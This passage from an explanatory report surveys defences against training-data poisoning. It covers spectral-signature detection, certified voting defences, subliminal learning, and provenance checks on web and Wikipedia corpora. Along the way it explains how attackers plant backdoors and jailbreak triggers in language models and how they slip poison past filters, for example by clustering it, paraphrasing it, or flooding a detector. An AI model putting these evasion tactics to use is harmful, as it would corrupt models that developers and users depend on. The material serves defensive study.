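The trusted examples must include the kind of input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) point out in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors, because backdoors cause no errors on ordinary inputs. Removing one sample at a time can also miss groups of poisoned samples. If 50 near-identical samples cause the same error, the model will probably still make it after one is removed.

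### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues adapted the robust mean estimation of the previous section to backdoors. A backdoored class contains two groups, the genuine members and a smaller group of images from elsewhere that carry the trigger. The network has to detect the trigger in order to classify the second group, so its features separate the groups more clearly than the raw pixels do. The method has five steps:

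1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute the features of its samples and their mean $\bar\phi$.
3. Find the direction $v$, a vector of length 1, in which the features vary most.
4. Give each sample the score
$$\tau_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$$
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train again from scratch.

The developer needs labels and an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, because the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. With a limit of 500 on CIFAR-10, it would discard 750 images per class, or about 15% of the dataset, most of them clean.

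In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. The network then gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. After one round of removal and retraining, this attack success rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data, and ordinary accuracy stayed at 92–93%. In one run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after removal, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

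The guarantee behind the method requires the two groups to be far apart. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, the distance between their means must satisfy

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The required distance is about 11 standard deviations when 5% of the samples are poisoned and about 77 when 0.1% are. The method may work at shorter distances, but rare poison has little effect on the direction in which a class varies most.

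An attacker can also keep the poisoned and clean samples close together, as the hidden-trigger backdoor does. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on classes of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and told the detector which class to search. The detector flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of those images was poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, where every attack it tested could reach a 100% success rate with 1% of the data poisoned.

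### How much damage a filter can rule out

Testing a filter against known attacks says little about attacks that nobody has tried. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any availability attack that has to pass a given filter. Let $F$ be the set of points that the filter accepts and $\rho$ the number of poisoned samples per clean sample. The average loss on clean data after the attack is then at most about

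$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\rho\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

Training minimises the total loss on clean and poisoned data, so the trained model's total is no higher than any other model's. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point that passes the filter, then with 30 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, its total loss per clean sample is at most $0.03+0.3\times0.2=0.09$. The trained model's average clean loss is part of its own total, so it is also at most 0.09.

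The bound assumes that training finds the true minimum, which holds for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. It also assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter does not remove important clean samples. Computing the bound requires clean data, so it can be used to compare filters in advance but cannot certify a model trained on suspect data.

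Steinhardt and colleagues first studied an ideal filter that knows the true class centres. It removes points that lie too far from their class centre, measured either as straight-line distance or along the line between the two centres. With 30 poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, they certified error rates of at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The same kind of filter did much worse on IMDB film reviews, where three poisoned samples per 100 raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker many directions to exploit.

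A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison, so an attacker can shift the estimates. This rotates the line between the centres and lets more extreme points through. At 30 poisoned samples per 100, the attack raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. At five or fewer per 100, the digits were still safe.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five filters. Two were the distance filters just described. The other three removed points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit the few main directions of variation in the data. Each filter discarded 5% of every class. With three poisoned samples per 100 clean ones, the attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier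 from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the developer used. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past the filters.

The attacks place poisoned points in tight clusters to get past the last three filters. This works because each point has close neighbours and training strongly pushes the model to fit the whole cluster. Clustering does little to weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers with two classes, an attacker can replace any set of poisoned points with copies of just two, one per class, as long as the region the filter accepts stays fixed and convex. Small random changes keep the copies from being exact duplicates. Distance filters are harder to fool this way, because a few points barely move a class average. The attacker therefore searches for the most damaging points that the distance filters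 accept.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the developer's method, so the error rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The filters still limited the damage. Without a limit on distance, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. One of the attacks had almost no effect on the handwritten digits, even at three poisoned samples per 100.

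### Filtering language corpora

Most of these detectors compare a sample with others of its class, but pretraining documents have no class labels. Developers instead use filters built mostly to improve data quality, and each filter catches only certain kinds of poison.

Deduplication removes repeated text, but it works poorly on poison that forms a small part of many different pages. Graf and colleagues found that a filter for duplicate documents did not affect whether their planted comments survived. Comparing shorter passages would catch a comment posted word for word on thousands of pages, but an attacker can have a language model write each comment differently.

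A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. It should easily catch documents with hundreds of random tokens, like those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it can miss a short string because it averages over the whole document. Suppose a page has 1,000 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and a comment adds 20 random tokens, each with a predicted probability of 1 in 60,000. The page's perplexity rises only to about 23. Scoring short passages separately would expose the string, but it would also flag serial numbers, rare names and computer code, and it would still miss false claims written in fluent prose.

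Quality classifiers have a similar weakness, because they score each page as a whole. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, then deleting them or filtering them more strictly. A developer could also compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user content with more suspicion.

Defenders can rewrite a corpus without first detecting which samples are poisoned. In the test by Graf and colleagues mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each page in the style of Wikipedia, in passages of up to 225 words. This removed nearly all the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. Documents meant to plant a jailbreak usually lost their trigger, but 70% kept the harmful answer. An attacker can make up for the lost claims by posting about one and a half times as many comments. Rewriting would probably also preserve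 a backdoor described in ordinary prose, such as the stated rule about file paths in the work by Hu and colleagues, though they did not test this.

Language models can also check each sample for poisoning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model acting as judge found every sample containing a known artificial trigger in an instruction dataset, as did a simple count of unusually frequent words. On a poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, the word count found nothing, while a judge given a description of the attack found every poisoned sample. Without such a description, the judge also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

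### Searching for 250 documents in a billion

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 90% of poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. It finds 225 poisoned documents and flags about a million clean ones. The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

$$\frac{0.9\times 250}{0.9\times 250+0.001\times 999{,}999{,}750}\approx 0.0002$$

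or about 1 in 4,400. At one minute per document, checking all the flagged documents would take one person about eight working years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 4.4 million.

A developer who only wants a safe model doesn't need to know which flagged documents are actually poisoned. Deleting everything the detector flags would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But if the detector wrongly flagged 7.8% of documents, the developer would delete 78 million clean ones, possibly including most of the text on some subjects or in some dialects.

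An attacker who expects the detector to catch 90% of poisoned documents can plant 2,500 so that 250 remain. The 90% rate is also hard to guarantee, because the attacker can change the poison until the detector misses more of it.

### Subliminal learning

Inspection assumes that a harmful sample contains something recognisably related to the harm. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one language model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the set-up:

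1. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, and have it continue lists of numbers.
2. They delete any output that refers to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names cats more than it did before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the original filter had removed 23–38% of the number lists for breaking the required format, so the remaining lists were not obviously defective.

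One explanation starts from the weights that teacher and student share. Suppose training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$ from the common starting point. On any input, its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$, and

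$$\Delta\cdot\big(J^\top J\Delta\big)=\|J\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. An instruction to love cats doesn't change the teacher's weights, but according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, it acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to imitate.

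Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, model size and architecture, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them. If that result holds up, a developer can't rule out subliminal learning just by training a different model from the one that generated the data.

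Subliminal learning can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when all the weights were fine-tuned instead of using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It also depended on using the same system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in training and testing. In one setting, a student trained on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under the same prompt and 13% under an empty one, compared with 9% before training. This makes number lists an unreliable way to poison a model.

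When the trait does pass to the student, inspecting the student's weights may work better than inspecting the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the weight changes that low-rank adaptation produces, without access to the training data.

### Poison that inspection cannot find

Draganov and colleagues extended subliminal learning to ordinary instructions and answers. Their poisoned data made models favour a chosen person, country or religion, even when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it came from different companies. The judge and the word count that had caught simpler poison flagged less than 6% of these samples, even when given the target and the method. They flagged clean data at about the same rate, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning.

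Spectral signatures and three other detectors based on text features failed. A classifier trained on real examples of the poison stopped the attack for only one of four targets. Paraphrasing every answer cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named Ronald Reagan as a favourite from 78% to 24%, but did not reduce the model's preference for the United Kingdom.

Almost all these experiments used datasets in which every sample was poisoned. Success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The results therefore do not show that a few hundred such documents could poison a web-scale corpus. The danger is greatest for a developer who fine-tunes on a whole dataset from one untrusted source.

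Draganov and colleagues recommend testing the finished model and examining its internal activity, in addition to filtering the data. When they asked models directly about their preferences, another model flagged a problem in every test of the basic attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

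## Training methods that tolerate poison, and certified guarantees

A developer who cannot find the poisoned samples can still try to limit their effect on the trained model. Some training methods reduce the success of known attacks but offer no guarantee. Certified defences guarantee that a particular prediction would stay the same under any attack up to a stated size.

### Training that weakens the poison

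The table shows four methods without a proof, all tested with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The results for pasted patches and poisoned batches come from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), and the others come from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022).

| Method | Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
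| Clipping gradients and adding noise | Witches' Brew | 45% → 2% | 95.0% → 80.7% |
| Pasting random image patches | Backdoor, checkerboard trigger | 70% → 26% | 91.8% → 91.4% |
| Pasting random image patches | Backdoor, logo trigger | 80% → 26% | 91.7% → 91.2% |
| Training on poisoned batches | Witches' Brew, larger pixel changes | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% |
| Dropping isolated samples | Witches' Brew | 45% → 2% | 95.0% → 92.5% |
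| Dropping isolated samples | Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |

For each batch of $B$ samples, **clipping and noise** shortens every gradient $g_i$ that is longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise before averaging:

$$\bar g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\text{noise}\right)$$

Poisoned samples often have gradients of unusual size or direction, which is why *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) tested limiting the size of each sample's gradient and adding noise during training. With enough noise, this defence also provides differential privacy, which limits how much one training sample can change the probability of any result. But the limit weakens with each added sample. If one sample can at most double a probability, ten could raise it up to about a thousandfold,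 so the guarantee gives little protection against hundreds of poisoned samples. The noise also lowers accuracy and doesn't always stop the attack. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 85% of the time with enough noise to cut accuracy from 92% to 70%.

**Strong data augmentation** reduces accuracy much less. CutMix, the version in the table, pastes a patch from one training image onto another, so the network learns not to rely on any single small patch. Geiping and colleagues tested it on 4-by-4-pixel triggers in 5% of the training images. Patches of random noise worked almost as well as CutMix against the checkerboard trigger, but the logo trigger still succeeded 66% of the time.

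**Poisoned-batch training** exposes the network to poison that the developer makes during training:

1. Split each batch at random into images to poison and images that serve as practice targets.
2. Pick a wrong label for the targets.
3. Alter the first group with a few steps of a known attack, aimed at the network's current weights.
4. Train on the whole batch with its original labels.

The network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. The attackers in these tests knew about the defence and trained their surrogate models in the same way, but they failed in all 20 trials, a result consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Training against Witches' Brew also protected against other attacks, and cut the success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor from 56% to 3%. The main drawback is that training took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

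**Dropping isolated samples** aims to remove the poisoned images that an attack depends on. Yang and colleagues found that about 8% of 500 Witches' Brew images were enough for the attack to succeed, and that it failed without them. Early in training, these images' gradients become unlike those of any other image in their class. Every few epochs, the method selects typical images from each class, assigns every other image to the one with the most similar gradient, and drops any selected image with no others assigned to it. Training with this method took 110 minutes instead of 78.

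In a direct comparison against the stronger version of Witches' Brew, training on poisoned batches and dropping isolated samples both reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to zero, with accuracies of 88.0% and 89.1% respectively. An attacker might get around the dropping of isolated samples by making the effective poison images resemble one another, much as Koh and colleagues clustered poison to evade filters. Yang and colleagues expect this to require a lot of computation, but they did not test it.

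### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a certified defence that works with any kind of model:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of $k$ parts, based only on the sample's own content. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by $k$.
2. The developer trains one model on each part, with a fixed order of samples and a fixed random seed, so the same data always produce the same model.
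3. Each model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

Inserting or deleting a sample changes only one part, because the rule ignores all other samples. The other $k-1$ models train on exactly the same data as before and vote as before. One poisoned sample can therefore change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, and ties go to the winner, the prediction is safe against $r$ insertions or deletions as long as

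$$v_1-r\ \ge\ v_2+r,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\le\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}$$

With 62 votes against 30, the certificate is 16. Sixteen changes produce a tie at 46, which the original winner still wins, but a seventeenth could make the vote 45 to 47. If ties went to the runner-up, the certificate would be 15. Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one insertion, so 16 changes cover eight altered samples.

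The developer can calculate the certificate without clean data. If the training set contains at most 16 inserted samples, the vote would have had the same winner without them. That winner may still be wrong, because the proof covers only the effect of the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

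The table's last column gives the largest number of insertions and deletions at which the vote was both correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified for half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
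| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

No certificate can exceed $k/2$, so large certificates need many parts. But more parts leave each model with less data, and on CIFAR-10 going from 50 parts to 250 made the typical certificate smaller. A certificate of nine images is also small compared with the 500 images that Witches' Brew used on the same dataset. For comparison, an ordinary network is about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10.

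### Attacks that change only labels

Much stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies the average prediction of models trained on randomly altered labels. Suppose there are two classes and each label flips with probability $q$. If an attacker has changed $r$ labels, any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most $((1-q)/q)^r$ times as likely as before. If the wrong class originally wins a share $p$ of the votes, its share after the attack is therefore at most

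$$p\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{r}$$

With $q=0.4$ and $p=5\%$, five changed labels can raise this share to at most 38%, so the prediction is safe. With six, the bound exceeds half and the guarantee no longer holds. Tighter bounds can certify predictions against more changed labels. Training thousands of models on noisy labels would take a lot of computation, but for linear classifiers the developer can calculate the average directly.

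Levine and Feizi adapted their vote to the same problem. Each model is trained on all the images but only the labels in its own part. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and would stay correct with up to 645 changed labels on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10. For the method based on randomly altered labels, the figures were fewer than 200 on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10. The vote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89%, far higher than when the images themselves might be poisoned.

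### Overlapping subsets

The random training sets used in bagging can overlap. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging still limits the effect of poison, because most small random samples contain none of it. On MNIST, they certified 91.1% accuracy with 100 training examples altered, deleted or inserted.

Random subsets limit the spread of poison only slightly better than fixed parts. Levine and Feizi calculated that if each model uses 50 of 60,000 labels and an attacker changes 200 labels, the changed labels appear in 15.4% of random subsets and at most 16.7% of fixed parts. Bagging, which uses random subsets, must estimate its vote shares from a limited number of models, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

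*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the subsets overlap without any randomness. It splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ parts, so every sample helps train $d$ known models. If half of those models already vote for the runner-up, poisoning the sample can narrow the lead by only half as much as in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of test images certified against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%, but it required 1,600 models instead of 50.

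The certified accuracies above are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for every test image. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead calculate how many predictions a single poisoned dataset could change. The attacker has to use the same limited amount of poison against all the test images, so the guaranteed accuracy can be higher.

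### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how much certificates can improve. They conjectured that if the most data-efficient learner needs $m$ clean samples to predict an input accurately, no defence with $n$ training samples can tolerate more than $n/m$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

Suppose two possible data sources require different predictions but differ in only a share $\delta$ of their samples. A learner needs about $1/\delta$ clean samples to tell them apart, while an attacker who changes a share $\delta$ of the training set can make one look like the other. A task that needs more data is therefore easier to poison. The group proved the conjecture for three simplified problems, including one in which each class follows a bell curve.

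If the conjecture is true, splitting the data into parts of about $m$ samples is close to the best possible defence, and progress has to come from models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on traffic signs, at similar accuracy, by varying the training images more. The limit concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the power of availability attacks, because the same poison may not work on many inputs at once.

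### Bounding the parameters during training

Another approach certifies a single model trained on all the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates, for each parameter, an interval containing every value that training could reach under a permitted attack. If a prediction stays the same for all parameters within these intervals, no such attack can change it.

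The intervals have to account for every training step. Suppose the attacker controls 5 of the 100 samples in each batch, and training clips each sample's gradient for a given weight to between −1 and 1. The attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight's interval grows by 0.001 on each side per step. If these shifts add up, the interval extends by 1 on each side after 1,000 steps. The clean gradients also vary within the interval, which can widen it further. A long training run can therefore produce intervals too wide to certify anything, even if no real attack could reach their edges.

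*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends these bounds to differential privacy and to unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a model). *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids the loose intervals by writing the poison, every gradient step and the final prediction as one optimisation problem. For a fixed starting point and order of samples, solving it determines exactly whether a successful attack exists. The problem grows with every training step and larger problems of this kind can be extremely hard to solve, so the method is probably practical only for small models and short training runs.

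### What certification would cost for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applied the vote to language models. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the models have to vote on every token before any model can generate the next one.

A developer may also care more about whether an answer becomes harmful than whether it changes. Suppose 100 models cast 60 votes for one token, 30 for a harmless alternative and 10 for a harmful one, with ties going to the original winner. Sixteen changed votes could make the harmless alternative win, but it would take 26 to make the harmful token win. Ghitu and Wicker calculate the threshold for the harmful token, which gives a larger certificate against a specific bad output.

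One test of the method used an agent that chooses among 150 tools. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts, and a model with 1 billion parameters was fine-tuned on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. One answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

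The guarantees were much weaker for preference data, which the group split into only 20 parts. For one model, they covered an average of six tokens of an answer against one changed sample and less than one token against nine. But when an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any guarantee covered, voting cut the highest attack success rate in the tests from 49% to 6%.

These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote.

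Certifying a model against 250 poisoned pretraining documents would require a lead of about 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 separately pretrained models, even if they all agreed. If the winner typically got 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, it would take about 715. Splitting the 11 trillion tokens mentioned earlier for a 520-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave 22 billion tokens for each, enough for a model with only 1.1 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would also have to run all 500 models to generate each token of an answer.

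A vote among fewer models might still help, even without a certified guarantee. The proof assumes that one poisoned document can control a model, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 were not enough to plant a backdoor. If ten models were trained on separate parts of a corpus containing 250 poisoned documents, each would be trained on only about 25 of them. But each model would also have only a tenth of the clean data, and an attacker could respond by planting several thousand poisoned documents.

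## Provenance and integrity of training corpora

A developer can also control where the data comes from and check that nobody has changed it since. These checks don't require anyone to recognise poison, so they can stop samples that every content filter would accept. How well they work depends on how the attacker got the poison into the data.

### Checking downloads against a hash

Split-view poisoning works because a dataset's list of web addresses doesn't fix what each address will return. A maintainer can close this gap by adding a cryptographic hash of every file to the list. A hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. If $x_i$ is the image the maintainer saw and $x_i'$ is the one a user downloads later, the user keeps the download only if

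$$H(x_i')=H(x_i)$$

The buyer of an expired domain would then need a different image with the same hash. Nobody has publicly shown how to make such an image for SHA-256, the hash function that Carlini and colleagues recommend.

The check also rejects harmless changes, because websites often resize, crop or re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M images from 2018 and downloaded from the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Enforcing the hashes would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Nearly all of them were probably harmless, since the search for tampering described earlier found nothing malicious in this dataset.

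A perceptual hash would keep more images because it gives similar-looking ones the same or nearly the same string, so a resized copy still passes. But an attacker can adjust the pixels of a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and researchers have already fooled perceptual hashes this way. Clean-label poison might not need this adjustment, because its changes to an image are about as small as the ones a perceptual hash is designed to ignore.

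When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of their ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two did not check them. After the group contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. VGG Face and COYO-700M remained without them. The group also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought. The check protects only users who turn it on.

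### Making snapshots harder to time

Hashes don't help against frontrunning poisoning, in which the bad edit is already on the page when the curator copies it. Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its snapshots.

The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who can't predict when an article's turn will come has to keep the edit in place until it does. Moderators of English Wikipedia took an average of 2.5 hours to undo a bad edit. If copying takes 24 hours, the chance that it reaches a given article during those 2.5 hours is

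$$\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 10\%$$

so about 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. With a predictable order, an attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the copying would succeed about a third of the time, because 32% of reversals take longer than an hour. Random order therefore cuts the odds to roughly a third of what they were. (The 6.5% given earlier for English Wikipedia is a deliberately cautious minimum and can't be compared with the 10%.) The protection weakens if the attacker uses several accounts to restore the edit. Four separate stretches of 2.5 hours would cover 10 of the 24 hours and raise the chance to about 42%.

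The second change is to delay releasing the snapshot and apply only the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, since an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

The 90% figure covers only edits that were eventually reversed. It leaves out edits that nobody noticed, which are the kind a careful attacker would try to make. Attackers could also choose articles that get little attention or languages with few moderators.

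Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since rebuilt its exports, but apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims as guaranteed service levels and retiring the old system. The Phabricator record of the January 2026 decision to publish only monthly describes the new files as more stable. Neither page mentions poisoning, random order or a waiting period. Dropping the mid-month snapshot does, however, halve an attacker's opportunities.

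The new exports also come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These let users confirm that they have received the file Wikimedia made, but the checksum will match even if that file contains vandalism.

Developers who use Wikimedia's commercial service can add their own delay before accepting new edits. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a score that estimates how likely editors are to undo each edit. In its example the probability of a revert is 74%, and a cautious customer could wait for the next version of the article. The service also reports signals such as whether an article is protected against some editors. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that these signals are not filters or judgements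 of quality, so customers decide for themselves whether to use an edit.

### Unchanged is not the same as honest

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. A file that was already poisoned will still pass the check, so the date of the hash matters. If a maintainer computes hashes from freshly downloaded images two years after collecting a dataset, any image that an attacker swapped during those two years will pass as the original.

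Users must also trust the maintainer. Someone who breaks into the maintainer's account could change a caption and its hash together, or send one company a doctored list and everyone else the genuine one. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log modelled on certificate transparency, which records websites' security certificates. If every user can see the same log, a maintainer can't secretly give them different lists.

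The maintainer can keep such a log compact by hashing every document, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Publishing this hash commits the maintainer to the whole corpus. In a corpus of a billion documents, a user can check any one of them with about 30 more hashes, since $2^{30}$ is about a billion.

Open crawls are harder to protect, because Common Crawl has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with. Carlini and colleagues mention accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. This would stop someone who controls a few domains, but it could favour an organisation that publishes the same text on many sites, as the Pravda network does.

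### Records of origin

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what was done to it. Existing records are often poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the history of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them, and many of the licences they did list were wrong. The audit examined legal rights rather than tampering, but a developer who can't find out who licensed a dataset will probably also struggle to find out who edited it.

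*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting advanced models from tampering, recommends recording a stable source address and a timestamp for each pretraining document. For synthetic data, it also recommends recording which model wrote each sample, because a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when the text seems unrelated to them (subliminal learning). The report further recommends that developers log every filter and transformation, require several people to approve changes to a dataset, and periodically recompute the data's hashes to check for alterations.

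The log itself has to resist tampering. One common design links each entry to the one before it. If $r_t$ describes the $t$-th change to the data, the log stores

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},\,r_t)$$

If an insider rewrites an old entry, every later hash changes and no longer matches the copies that other people hold. Digital signatures also identify who made each change. Each signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature doesn't stop an authorised employee from adding poisoned data, but investigators can see whose key approved it.

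A bill of materials for an AI system lists the datasets and pretrained models used to build it, much like the component lists that software companies supply. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, a company can use the list to identify which of its products to replace. Keeping such records for the model itself takes much more storage. Banerjee and Aarne point out that saving the weights, gradients and data batch at every training step would overwhelm most storage systems, and they know of no practical solution.

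### Trusting some sources more than others

A developer with good records of where its data came from can treat sources differently. Graf and colleagues, who studied poisoned web comments, propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By their figures, this rule would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages, but it would not guard against attackers who register accounts.

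Removing comments during text extraction would be more thorough. If the extraction software recognised and deleted 90% of them, an attacker would have to visit ten times as many pages. Useful text would be lost mainly from forums and question-and-answer sites, where user posts are most of the content and often the reason for including the page.

Website owners can help prevent poisoning through comments by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and looking for repetitive comments. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so changing one platform's default settings could protect a large number of sites.

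Lists of distrusted publishers are less effective because text spreads to other sites. In the Chinese web data that Waight and colleagues studied, such a list would have missed most of the documents that matched state-coordinated news.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Provenance records are also useful after an attack. Suppose testers find that a model recommends a dangerous drug whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The developer can search the corpus for the phrase, look up where the matching documents came from, and remove everything from those sources. When the poison doesn't contain the phrase, the developer has to estimate which samples caused the behaviour.

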